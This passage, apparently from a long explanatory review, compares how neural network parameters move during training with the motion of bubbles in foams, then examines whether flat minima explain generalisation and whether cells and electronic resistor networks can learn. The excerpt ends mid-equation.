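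Shiromani also compared the parameter changes with random changes of the same size. Over periods of 30,000 steps or more, the real changes affected the model's predictions on ordinary prose about as much as random ones did. On mathematics and code, the real changes had up to 25 times the effect of random ones, so the model was still learning something there. Over periods longer than 400,000 steps, the exponent was different, and distance grew in proportion to the number of steps. These periods included the early part of the run, when the learning rate was higher, so a change in the training schedule can look like a change in the type of diffusion.

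*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) avoids this problem because its model, OpenCoder-1.5B, trained at a constant learning rate. In the one layer studied, a typical parameter would have moved about 0.047 in 25,000 steps if successive steps had been independent. It moved about 65% of that distance early in training and 30% late in training. Wilam describes this as a walk confined to a region that gradually tightens. The set of neurons that responded most strongly to each of 169 elements of the Python language kept changing until the end of training, although the model's accuracy on elements where grammar determines the next symbol had levelled off within the first 4%.

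*Almost Bayesian* (2025) also applied a sub-diffusive model to small language models and image classifiers. Together, these results support Penn Engineering's statement that training "involves continually adjusting" a model's parameters, but they do not support a match with the foam's super-diffusion, because the exponents in late training are around or below 1. The comparison might work better early in a language model's training, but Pythia's developers saved copies of the model only every 1,000 steps for most of the run, which is too seldom to show individual jumps.

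### Noise, terrain or step size

Researchers disagree about why networks move in these ways. Chen and colleagues recount that Umut Şimşekli and colleagues proposed heavy-tailed noise as the cause. On this view, a random sample of the training data occasionally gives an extremely inaccurate estimate of the slope, and the resulting jump can carry the network out of a narrow minimum. Training on all the data at once should then remove the jumps. Using larger samples should help less than it would if the noise followed a bell curve. Averaging 100 examples cuts bell-curve noise, which has a tail parameter of 2, by a factor of 10, but it cuts noise with a tail parameter of 1.5 by a factor of only 4.6.

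The tail parameter of the gradients in Chen and colleagues' main example was 1.09 during the first 1,000 steps and 1.58 near the end of training. These figures combine the gradients of all the network's parameters. Suppose every parameter's gradient follows a bell curve, with a typical size of 1 for 99% of parameters and 10 for the rest. About 0.3% of all the gradients would then be larger than 10. A single bell curve of the same overall width would almost never produce gradients that large. Heavy tails in the combined data therefore do not show that the network makes rare, sudden jumps.

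Chen and colleagues attribute the jumps to the shape of the loss landscape instead. They built a two-dimensional fractal landscape and moved a point downhill on it with bell-curve noise. The point was super-diffusive until it reached the final basin and sub-diffusive afterwards, as in their networks. On a landscape without the fractal structure, it got stuck. But the gradients in this model had a tail parameter of 1.9, so their tails were much lighter than those in the networks. Changing the sample size from 128 to 1,024 images altered the networks' early exponent by no more than about 15%, which supports their view.

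Ly and Gong (2025) removed the noise altogether in *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes*. Their landscape is multifractal, meaning its roughness varies from place to place. A number $H$ between 0 and 1 describes the roughness at each point, and the height typically changes by about $d^H$ over a small distance $d$. When the distance shrinks by a factor of 100, the change in height shrinks by a factor of about 25 where $H$ is 0.7, but only about 4 where $H$ is 0.3. The landscape is rougher where $H$ is lower because it still has large bumps at small scales.

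Plain gradient descent on this landscape was briefly super-diffusive and then sub-diffusive. Once the point settles into a basin, the theory predicts a short-time exponent of 1 or $2 - 2H$, whichever is smaller. A basin with $H = 0.7$ should give 0.6, and one with $H = 0.3$ should give 1. Simulations agreed well with this formula. The late exponent of 0.78 in Chen and colleagues' network would require an $H$ of 0.61, but nobody has independently measured $H$ for that network.

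Some evidence suggests that real loss landscapes vary in roughness. Ly and Gong examined two-dimensional slices through the landscape of an image classifier and found a range of roughness. The network moved into a smoother basin as it trained. Török and Bartha, in *Multifractal Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, measured how the loss of another image classifier responded to changes of different sizes in random directions. The responses became more uniform during training. Both methods sample only a tiny part of a space with millions of dimensions.

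In their 2024 talk, Crocker and colleagues similarly suggested that a foam has a fractal landscape "stratified by energy", with different kinds of motion at different heights. But the mechanism in Ly and Gong's model cannot explain why the foam moves. The point in their model escapes local minima because its steps are too long for it to settle, a condition called the edge of stability that also occurs in real networks. With shorter steps, it stops in a nearby minimum. The Penn simulations used steps no longer than half the stability limit, and the foam kept moving because ripening changed the landscape.

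In Kunin and colleagues' account, step size, momentum, noise and curvature together produce the exponent. This account does not require heavy-tailed noise or fractal terrain, and it has passed the most quantitative tests of the three. However, it assumes that the network is already in a simple bowl, so it does not explain the descent, the stage most relevant to Penn's comparison. It also does not explain why the bowl has steep sides. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) links unstable training to sharp valleys in the loss landscape and notes that the reason for such valleys is still largely unknown.

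Each explanation could be right for a different stage of training. A useful test would train the same network twice from the same starting point, once on random samples and once on all the data, and record every step. If the large jumps and super-diffusion remained without sampling, heavy-tailed sampling noise could not be their cause. The researchers would also have to subtract the steady downhill drift before fitting an exponent.

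### Crocker's toy model

In the toy model that Crocker presented in March 2026, heavy-tailed kicks push a point sideways as it moves downhill. The talk's abstract describes the kicks as "uncorrelated", meaning each is independent of the one before. Crocker suggests that the resulting motion is common in gradient descent on many high-dimensional landscapes.

Heavy tails alone would not make the model super-diffusive by the usual measure. If a kick has a size of 10 once in every 100 steps and zero otherwise, its mean square is 1, the same as for a kick of size 1 at every step, so the formula for drift and jitter gives the same mean squared displacement for both. The share prices that the Penn group once analysed, for example, had very heavy tails but showed ordinary diffusion. Drift would add super-diffusion, but the jitter would be visible first and the straight motion later, which is the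 reverse of what happens in a foam.

If the kicks have infinite variance, with a tail parameter of $\alpha$, the typical squared distance instead grows as time to the power of $2/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 1.4$, roughly the lowest value in the Penn group's emulsion, the power is 1.43, close to the 1.38 that the group measured. This may be part of what Crocker has in mind, but the match could only hold over a limited range, because no droplet can jump farther than the size of its container. The model might also include a curved slope that pulls the point back after each kick, which would change the exponents again.

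The abstract gives no equation, so readers can't tell which version Crocker used. It also omits the strength of the kicks, the measurements that the model reproduced and how closely it matched them. As of early December 2026, no paper on the toy model seems to have been published. A conference abstract is good evidence of what a speaker proposed and when, but it doesn't let other researchers repeat the calculation or look for cases where the model fails.

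Even a full paper would have to do more than reproduce the motion, because other mechanisms can produce it too. Chen and colleagues obtained super-diffusion from bell-curve noise on fractal terrain, and Ly and Gong obtained it with no noise at all. The simulated foam has no random kicks either, so the kicks in Crocker's model presumably stand in for the irregular shape of the energy landscape. The Penn group could test whether this substitution is justified by checking whether the sideways movements in its simulated foam are independent of one another.

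### Foam and network side by side

The table combines measurements from different foams and networks because no published study has applied the same analysis to both. The late exponents for language models are for squared displacement.

| | Foam or emulsion | Neural network | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement exponent | 1.38 in the emulsion, after nearly straight motion over short times in simulations | Above 1 early and 0.78 late in an image classifier; about 0.7 to 1.1 late in language models | Agreement early in training, clash late |
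| Path geometry | Fractal dimension of about 1.4; straight over short distances, winding over long ones | Dimension of 1.32 to 2.67 in an image classifier; early path is straighter over long distances | Values overlap, but the order clashes; early data missing for language models |
| Size of jumps | Heavy-tailed at low drag; energy changes closer to a bell curve at high drag | Heavy-tailed gradients in an image classifier, with all parameters combined | Agreement at low drag only; data missing for language models |
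| Ageing | Rearrangements become rarer as bubbles grow; motion dies away without ripening | Motion slows while the loss falls, then becomes steady at a fixed learning rate | Agreement during the descent, clash afterwards |
| Source of disturbance | Ripening, which steadily changes the landscape | Random data samples and long steps on a fixed landscape | Clash |

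## Whether flat regions explain why neural networks generalise

Riggleman told Penn Engineering that engineers don't want to push a network into the deepest possible valley of its loss landscape. In Riggleman's account, a network generalises because it stays in flatter regions, "where lots of solutions perform similarly well". This combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that training ends in flat regions, that flatness makes networks generalise, and that a very low training loss does harm.

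### How the idea began

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed keeping networks simple by shortening the description of their weights, the parameters that multiply a network's inputs. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber connected this idea to flat minima in 1997. At a flat minimum, small errors in the parameters raise the loss only slightly, so the parameters can be written with fewer digits. If a rise in loss of 0.005 is acceptable, a parameter can be off by 0.1 where the curvature is 1, but only by 0.01 where it is 100, so the flatter minimum needs about one fewer decimal digit per parameter. A shorter description makes the network a simpler rule, and a simple rule that fits the data is less likely to have fitted chance patterns.

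According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also required the minimum to be equally flat for every parameter, because flatness alone doesn't guarantee a short description.

Another argument for flat minima is that if the landscape for new data has the same shape as the landscape for the training data but is shifted slightly to one side, the loss rises less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. This advantage depends on how the landscape changes. If new data instead tilt it slightly, a flat minimum moves much farther than a sharp one and does worse.

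In 2016, Nitish Keskar and colleagues gave the idea experimental support by linking the poorer test performance of networks trained on large random samples to sharper minima. In 2020, Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters. SAM improved the accuracy of image classifiers.

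Foret and colleagues also proved a guarantee, which *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) restates. With high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within $\rho$, plus a term that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of examples. For a million parameters, 50,000 examples and a weight vector ten times as long as $\rho$, that term is about 9.6. A network that guesses at random among ten classes has an average loss of 2.3, so the guarantee is of no practical use at this size.

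### The same function with different sharpness

In 2017, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that the sharpness of a minimum can change without any change in what the network does. A network with two parameters is enough to see why. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is

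$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$$

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a loss of zero, and both networks give the same output for every possible input. They therefore generalise equally well. At any minimum of this loss, the Hessian matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are zero and $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Raising $w_2$ by 0.1 increases the loss from zero to 0.005 at the first point and from zero to 0.5 at the second.

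Larger networks can also be rescaled without changing their output. The most common artificial neuron passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying everything that enters it by 10 and dividing everything that leaves it by 10 doesn't change the network's output. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in networks of such neurons, any minimum with some curvature has arbitrarily sharp equivalents. In deep networks, rescaling can make many directions sharp at once.

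Measuring flatness by the size of the low-loss region instead of by curvature doesn't help. In the example, this region is a band along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$. The band narrows as it extends, but its area is infinite. Every minimum on the curve lies in this same region, so by this measure they are all equally flat.

The objection shows that a network doesn't need a flat minimum to generalise. Flatness could still be a useful guide to the networks people train, which might rarely end up at points as lopsided as (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among the minima standard training finds, those that generalise better tend to be flatter.

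### Measures that rescaling cannot change

Researchers responded with measures of sharpness that rescaling does not change. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which scales each test change to the size of the parameter. In the two-parameter network, raising $w_2$ by 10% takes it from 1 to 1.1 at one point and from 0.1 to 0.11 at the other. At both points the product becomes 1.1 and the loss 0.005, so they count as equally sharp.

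*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested how well adaptive sharpness predicts errors on new data. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of two networks always makes more errors, −1 if the flatter one always does, and 0 if there is no relation.

| Networks | Number | Adaptive sharpness and test error |
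|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Correlation near zero or negative |
| CLIP image models, most of them trained further on ImageNet | 72 | No useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter models did worse on sketches and other unusual pictures |
| BERT language models trained further on one task | 50 | Correlation no higher than 0.04 |
| Convolutional networks on small photographs | 200 | Strong correlation among networks with similar training, but −0.36 to 0.30 overall |
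| Vision transformers on small photographs | 200 | As low as −0.68 for one version of the measure |

The BERT result is especially clear because the models differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Their error rates on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, and a model's sharpness was almost no help in predicting where it fell in that range.

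Andriushchenko and colleagues think sharpness mainly reflects the learning rate. Networks trained with higher learning rates, which make training steps longer, tended to be flatter. Longer steps often help when a network starts from scratch, but can damage useful features when it has already learned from a larger dataset. Flatness therefore correlates with better performance in the first case and worse performance in the second.

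They also showed that no single measure can work for all data. In a simple model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the weights' absolute values, and another equals the largest of them. Weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) score 1 on both versions, while weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) score 2 on the sum and 0.5 on the largest value, so which model is flatter depends on the version used. The sum is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the largest value is better if all of them do.

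Newer measures may do better. The title of *Rényi Sharpness* claims a strong correlation with generalisation, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that its measure tracks test performance on handwritten digits and small photographs where ordinary sharpness does not. In theory, rescaling does not affect that measure, but the estimate researchers can compute is not exactly invariant. Adaptive sharpness also looked promising on small image collections, but less so when Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on larger models.

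Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained many image classifiers with and without common aids to generalisation: weight decay, which shrinks the parameters; altered copies of the training pictures; and SAM, which Foret and colleagues designed to find flat minima. Contrary to the expected pattern, the aids, including SAM, often led to better test results and to sharper minima, even on measures of sharpness that rescaling can't change. In a comparison of 240 minima for each of two network designs, flatness went with a small gap between training and test performance among networks trained without any aids, but not among those trained with both altered pictures and SAM.

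The proposed explanation is that sharpness depends on what the network has to learn. A boundary that passes very close to examples on both sides needs precise parameters, even if the network classifies every new example correctly.

### Flat minima that only memorise

A correlation also wouldn't show that flatness causes generalisation. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest networks that fit the training data always generalise. Each input was a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct answer was the product of the first two numbers. In their experiments, each list had 30 numbers and the network trained on 100 examples.

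Bias terms are constants that shift the point at which a neuron responds. In a two-layer network without them, every flattest solution provably generalises if there are enough training examples. If the first layer has bias terms, each training example can have its own neuron, which responds to nothing else. This solution is as flat as any that fits the data, but it fails on every input outside the training set. SAM also failed to find a solution that generalised for this network.

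In a third design, which rescales the signals between layers, some of the flattest solutions fail to generalise, but SAM found one that does. Since these solutions are equally flat, something other than flatness must have led SAM to the good one. The networks are tiny and the task is artificial, but they are enough to disprove a general rule. Flatness can help a network generalise in some designs, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

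### Why random samples can favour flat ground

The claim that training ends in flat regions has better support, at least for SGD. The mechanism resembles an entropic force in physics, which comes from random motion rather than a slope in the energy.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a valley whose floor is level but whose width varies. As at the edge of stability, a point that swings from wall to wall drifts towards the wider end, but here noise causes the swings. If $g(y)$ is the curvature across the valley at position $y$ and $T$ is the strength of the noise, the point moves on average as if the floor had the height

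$$V_{\text{eff}}(y) = \tfrac{T}{2}\ln g(y)$$

The paper gives $T \ln g(y)$, which seems to omit a factor of ½ from the formula for the valley, but the direction of the push is the same. With the ½ included, a rise in curvature from 1 to 10 along the level valley floor has the same effect as a climb of $1.15T$, though this effect disappears without noise.

Di Carlo and colleagues then tested this on an image classifier. They trained several copies from different starting points and searched for paths of low loss between the resulting minima. The loss along these paths was nearly constant or lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose in the middle. They placed a network partway along such a path and trained it with SGD, returning it to the path after every 15 steps. It drifted back to the flatter end, even where the loss rose slightly along the way. Smaller samples and higher learning rates,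 which both make the noise stronger, sped up the drift.

This experiment is good evidence for an entropic force, because the drift changed as predicted when the researchers varied the noise. But they had to hold the network on the path, since it otherwise moved off in other directions. They suggest, but did not test, that such forces might keep networks away from solutions that generalise badly.

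The same mechanism answers part of Dinh and colleagues' objection. Two networks with the same function can have different curvatures, and curvature affects how SGD moves them. In Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, in *Neural Thermodynamics*, this becomes a general theory. When the learning rate is small, SGD behaves roughly as if it were lowering

$$F(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_B(\theta)\|^2$$

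where $L_B$ is the loss on a random sample and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over samples.

In the two-parameter network, suppose the correct answers vary randomly around 1 with a variance of 0.04, and each step uses one example. With a learning rate of 0.01, the extra term is 0.0002 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1). SGD therefore slowly moves the network along the valley floor towards the floor's flattest point, (1, 1), even though the average loss is the same everywhere on the floor. Gradient descent on all the data would stay at (10, 0.1).

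### When SGD ends on sharper ground

The extra term measures how much the slope varies between samples, which is not always the same as sharpness. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) works out the difference exactly for a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by a series of matrices. Such a network has infinitely many equally good minima, some of them arbitrarily sharp. The paper calculates which minima have the least variation in slope, and measures sharpness as the sum of all the curvatures.

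They found that these minima are the flattest only if the random errors in the training answers are equally large and unrelated across the network's outputs. If some outputs are noisier than others, SGD favours a sharper minimum. According to their formula, a two-layer network with two outputs has a sharpness of 8 when the noise is equal. When one output's noise is ten times the other's, the sharpness is 18.7, though minima with a sharpness of 8 still exist. In a very deep network, the same difference in noise would make the sharpness about six times the lowest possible value.

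Earlier theoretical work on noisy answers found a preference for flat minima, but it considered only networks with one output, where the noise can't be uneven. Xu and colleagues also point out that the direction in which sharpness changes during training is misleading. If every run ends at the same sharpness, the direction depends only on whether the network started above or below that level.

In experiments with several kinds of network, including transformers (the design behind most language models), more uneven noise led to sharper minima, as predicted. When the researchers switched a linear network from SGD to gradient descent on all the data, the sharpening stopped, which confirms that random sampling had caused it. They suggest that uneven noise might lead language models to sharper minima, because a word such as "the" is often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not.

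The theory applies to small learning rates, and Xu and colleagues say that large ones might suppress the sharpening. It therefore doesn't cover the edge of stability, where the step size limits the sharpness. Together, the theory and the entropic-force experiment suggest that SGD often moves towards flatter regions, but that the data can make it move towards sharper ones.

### Whether a very low loss does harm

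Part of Riggleman's account is about depth instead of flatness. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method that used all the training data at every step. The quasi-Newton method estimates the curvature to choose its direction and searches for the best step length. They trained four kinds of small network on handwritten digits from 75 starting points with each method, and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

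The quasi-Newton method reached a much lower training loss. In three of the four designs, its test loss first fell and then rose sharply, so lowering the training loss further did harm. The test loss did not rise this way in the fourth, an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to compress and restore its input. When the researchers stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two methods performed about equally well.

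Yu and Morozov conclude that SGD finds flatter minima, but they measured barriers instead of curvature. For each set of 48 solutions, they took 300 random pairs and looked for the lowest path between the two solutions in each pair. The barriers were lower between SGD solutions, again except in the autoencoder. Further quasi-Newton training raised the barriers in only two of the four designs, while test performance got worse in three. Overfitting and higher barriers don't always occur together, so the worse test performance at lower training loss may have little to do with the shape of the loss landscape. SGD and the quasi-Newton method differ in both their noise and their use of curvature, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

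Other networks generalise well even when they reach the lowest possible training loss. Geiger and colleagues' image classifiers, for example, reached a hinge loss of zero and still did well on new images. The successful networks in Wen and colleagues' experiments also fitted their training data completely.

When a classifier trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss, a deeper point can also be flatter. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers, and its score for the correct one rises from 2 to 5. The loss falls from 0.127 to 0.0067, and the curvature with respect to the score falls from 0.105 to 0.0066. This may account for some of what Mason-Williams and colleagues found, since networks without aids can often reach a lower training loss and would then look flatter for that reason alone.

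### What "flat" means for a foam

Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues call a foam's terrain flatter than a well-annealed glass's, based on the regions each material passes through. The flat-minima hypothesis instead compares different solutions for the same network, usually at the end of training.

At high drag, the foam is on a slope, not at a minimum. On ground with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 1, moving 0.1 uphill raises the energy by 0.1 from the slope and 0.005 from the curvature. The flat-minima hypothesis is about the curvature term at minima, where the slope is zero. Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues called the high-drag terrain "apparently smoother" in the 2023 preprint because the foam passed over barriers there without abrupt changes in energy. This kind of flatness is closer to the low barriers that Yu and Morozov measured than to low sharpness. Yu and Morozov's path-finding program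 also works on energy landscapes, so researchers could use it to compare a foam with a simulated glass.

Dinh and colleagues' objection does not affect the foam in the same way, because a foam's coordinates are positions in real space. Stretching one bubble's coordinates and shrinking another's would change the distances between them. The sharpness of a foam's landscape is a physical stiffness, while a network's sharpness has no such fixed meaning. Multiplying a network's loss by ten makes its sharpness ten times as large without moving any minimum. Comparing the foam's sharpness of 1 to 10 directly with a network's would therefore make little sense.

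Networks and foams also stay in flat regions for different reasons. Random sampling creates entropic forces that can push a network towards flatter regions, but the simulated foam has no such noise.

Penn Engineering says the bubbles reorganise within "broad, flat regions with similar characteristics". In a foam, the arrangements in such a region store similar amounts of energy, whereas a flat region matters for a network if the solutions in it also do well on new data. In the abstract of the 2026 talk, Crocker compares how the two systems move and does not mention generalisation. That comparison would still hold if flatness were unrelated to how well networks generalise.

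Ripening, in which gas moves between bubbles, is probably the closest thing a foam has to new data, since it shifts the foam's landscape much as a change of data shifts a network's. An arrangement whose energy stayed low during ripening would be robust in roughly the way the flat-minima argument requires. But engineers test a network on data from the same source after they have stopped adjusting it, whereas ripening keeps moving the landscape in one direction and the bubbles keep adjusting to it. A fairer test would be to hold the bubbles still, change their radii slightly, and see whether the energy rises less in a foam than in a glass.

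## Living cells and materials that learn

Penn Engineering also concludes from the comparison that learning, "in a broad mathematical sense", may be a common organising principle of physical, biological and computational systems, though whether this holds depends on what counts as learning. The announcement suggests that the idea could help engineers design adaptive materials. Crocker's group is now returning to the scaffolding inside living cells, which first led it to study foams.

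### Descending, adapting and learning

Gradient descent amounts to learning only when the quantity being lowered measures mistakes on a task. A marble sinking through honey lowers its energy, and so does a foam that has stopped ripening. An experimenter can show this just by measuring the energy over time while outside conditions stay the same, but a drop in energy alone is not evidence of learning.

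A system adapts if exposure to a condition changes it so that it copes better with that condition later, as bone does when it thickens under regular load. To show this, an experimenter starts with two samples that are alike, keeps one under load, leaves the other alone, and then tests both under the same load.

Learning a task from examples also requires an input, an output and a target. *Learning without neurons in physical systems* (2022) separates the parts of a material that respond to a stimulus from the parts that learn, which change in reaction to that response and so alter later responses. A loss function measures how far the behaviour is from the desired one. A convincing experiment would train identical copies towards different targets and check that each copy's output approaches its own target. Correct outputs for new inputs would show that the material can also generalise. *Target-Clamped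 Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026) requires only that a network match a given input to its target, but notes that machine learning generally uses many examples.

### The scaffold under a cell's surface

The cytoskeleton is a network of protein filaments that gives an animal cell its shape. Its actin cortex is the thin layer just beneath the cell's outer membrane, about half a micrometre thick in a cell 20 micrometres across, according to *Forces at the scale of the cell* (2025). The cortex consists of actin filaments, proteins that link them, and myosin motors that pull on them and keep the layer tense. The gaps in this mesh are roughly 50 to 150 nanometres wide, according to *The Cytoskeleton*.

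In a 2019 talk, *Why Is Everything Squishy?*, Crocker said that the cytoskeleton, soap foam, mayonnaise, ketchup and toothpaste all show power-law rheology, super-diffusion and avalanches. There is good evidence for the first two in cells. But *Rheology of rounded mammalian cells over continuous high-frequencies* found that a drug that stops actin from assembling cut the overall stiffness scale by a factor of 2.6, while the exponents changed only slightly. The exponents are therefore weak evidence of how the cortex is built.

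*Lévy distributed fluctuations in the living cell cortex* (Sivarajan, Shi and colleagues, 2023) did not support the avalanche account. The team, which included Crocker and Rodríguez-Cruz, grew cells on arrays of flexible silicone posts, each 1.8 micrometres wide. The moving cortex bent the posts, and the team tracked them for 30 minutes to within about half a nanometre. The squared displacement grew as time to a power between 1.0 and 1.4, a range that includes the Penn emulsion's 1.38. The tail parameter was about 1.8 in most of the cells, closer to a bell curve's value of 2 than the emulsion's lowest value of 1.4 was.

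Biologists call the largest jumps cytoquakes. Several groups, including Sivarajan and colleagues, had suspected that these were avalanches, in which one break sets off many others. To check, Sivarajan and colleagues averaged the 200 largest gradual jumps in each of several cell types. The averages matched the curve expected for chance extremes of a steady random process. The team also estimated that the largest events need only about a third of the energy stored in one tightly stretched actin filament, so the release of a single filament could be enough to cause one. The test excluded abrupt jumps towards a post's resting position, which made up about 20% of the total fluctuation. The team attributed these jumps mainly to posts coming loose.

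In the emulsion, by contrast, many droplets move together in an avalanche. Similar statistics can therefore come from cooperative events in one material and independent events in another. Sivarajan and colleagues suggest that cells and foams may resemble each other simply because both are viscoelastic solids, partly springy and partly fluid, driven by heavy-tailed noise. Such a material need not be learning, or even moving toward lower energy.

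### What counts as tunable matter

In the 2026 talk, Crocker proposed a different link, that the cortex and ripening foams are both "tunable matter", made of connected parts that follow simple rules and use only local information. In this view, the parts together "effectively perform gradient descent" on a global cost function.

*Tunable matter as a unifying paradigm for biological function*, by Liu, Shang and colleagues, uses the term more narrowly, although Crocker is a co-author. In its definition, the interactions between the parts can be tuned individually to meet the requirements of a collective function. Liu calls this a "double optimization" in her January 2026 slides, *Tunable Matter for Life*. In a protein, for example, evolution tunes the amino acid at each position so that the protein does its job, while the atoms move to lower their free energy. Liu's other examples include embryonic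 tissue, tumours and the actin cortex, but not foam.

A foam fits Crocker's definition fairly well. The bubbles move in ways that lower the overlap energy, while ripening changes their radii and lowers the total surface area. For example, when two bubbles of radius 1 become bubbles of radius 1.2 and 0.648, the sum of the squared radii falls from 2 to 1.86, so the surface area shrinks by 7%. Most of the information involved is local, though the rate at which gas flows through the liquid depends on the average bubble.

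The narrower definition is harder to satisfy, because it isn't clear what function the radii would be tuned for. The lowest point of this landscape is a single bubble, which is no longer a foam. If 1,000 bubbles of radius 1 ripened until only one was left, it would have a radius of 10 and a tenth of the original surface area.

The cortex is a better candidate because it has a function, which is to stay stiff under changing loads. On average, only three or four filaments meet at each of its junctions, whereas an unstressed network of springs needs six to be rigid. Tension makes the cortex rigid despite this shortfall. Cells also contain enzymes that cut slack filaments more readily than taut ones, and *Building rigid networks with prestress and selective pruning* (Galvani Cunha, Crocker and Liu, 2023) tested whether this preference helps keep the network rigid.

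Researchers simulated networks of 1,024 junctions under tension and removed springs one at a time. When they always removed the spring that stored the least energy, an initial stretch of 1% to 5% kept the network rigid at the connectivity found in cells. When they removed springs at random, the network needed an initial stretch of about 10%. In two networks of equal stiffness, the most heavily loaded filament would bear about 400 piconewtons after selective removal and 894 after random removal. Actin breaks at about 600 piconewtons, so only the selectively cut network would hold together.

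A simple cutting rule can therefore produce a useful property, but the simulation doesn't show that a living cortex descends a cost function. The computer compared every spring to find the slackest, which an enzyme can't do. The simulation also never added springs, while a cell replaces the filaments in its cortex about every 30 seconds.

Embryonic tissue allows a closer comparison with measurements. During one stage of development, a sheet of cells doubles in length in two hours without changing its area. *Epithelial convergent extension as a tuning process* simulated such a sheet with several rules for adjusting the tension along the borders between cells. One local rule, which Liu's slides give in full, is

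$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -\gamma\, T\, \ell \cos 2\theta$$

Here $T$ is the tension in a border, $\ell$ is its length, $\theta$ is its angle to the direction in which the sheet lengthens, and $\gamma$ sets the speed. Tension falls in borders that lie along that direction, where the cosine is 1, and rises in borders that lie across it, where the cosine is −1, so the sheet narrows and lengthens. Gradient descent on a global cost also lengthened the simulated sheet, but only local rules that used both length and angle reproduced key features of the real tissue. If the real tissue follows such rules, it lengthens without taking the steepest route down the global cost, and "gradient descent" describes the process only loosely.

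Learning in the strict sense is still only a theoretical possibility for cells. *Learning via mechanosensitivity and activity in cytoskeletal networks* (2025) models a network inspired by the cytoskeleton, in which bundles of filaments change their natural length when the force from molecular motors passes a threshold. *Molecular-scale, nonlinear actomyosin binding dynamics drive population-scale adaptation and evolutionary convergence* (2026) suggests that local learning may be a general strategy across physical systems. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a living cell's cortex on examples.

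### A circuit that adjusts itself

Researchers at Penn have built a physical system that does learn from examples. One of them is Douglas Durian, who introduced the bubble model of foam. Their system is a grid of transistors that act as adjustable resistors. The experimenters apply input voltages at some junctions and read the output at others. Current spreading through the grid produces the output without a processor.

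The grid has an identical twin. In the "free" copy, the experimenters apply only the inputs. In the "clamped" copy, they apply the same inputs and also hold the output closer to the target. According to LRSM's *An electronic metamaterial capable of decentralized physics-driven learning*, an account from Penn's materials laboratory, each resistor is compared only with its twin. Both then adjust by the same amount:

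$$\Delta G = t_h A_0 \left(V_F^2 - V_C^2\right)$$

$G$ is a control voltage that sets how well the resistor conducts, $V_F$ and $V_C$ are the voltage drops across it in the free and clamped copies, $t_h$ is the time allowed for the adjustment, and $A_0$ is a constant.

Suppose two resistors, each with a conductance of 1, connect a 1-volt supply to ground. The output is the voltage at the point between them, which is 0.5, and the target is 0.6. Clamping the output at 0.6 changes the voltage drop across the upper resistor from 0.5 to 0.4 and the drop across the lower one from 0.5 to 0.6. Subtracting the square of the clamped drop from the square of the original drop gives 0.09 for the upper resistor and −0.11 for the lower one. If the conductances change by these amounts, they become 1.09 and 0.89, and the unclamped output rises to 0.551. Another round brings it to 0.576. Each resistor's adjustment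 is calculated only from its own voltage drops, without separate information about the other resistor or the target.

This rule reduces the difference in electrical power between the two copies, which is zero when the free output equals the target. It performs gradient descent on a measure of error, as ordinary deep learning does, but in deep learning a computer uses the whole network to calculate each parameter's slope. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Materials That Learn* (2026), one speaker called local rules fundamentally different from how engineers currently train neural networks. If learning is a common principle, then, these systems share gradient descent but carry it out through different mechanisms.

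Real components are imperfect, and Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, studied what follows from that. They trained the circuit on two tasks in alternation. A perfect network would have settled on a setting that solves both, but theirs kept cycling. The cause was a small, constant error in each adjustment, mostly from the chips that multiply voltages, which pushed the control voltages by about 2 volts per second. Close to a solution, the settings follow

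$$\frac{d\mathbf{G}}{dt} = -\mathbf{M}(\mathbf{G} - \mathbf{G}^*) + \mathbf{B}$$

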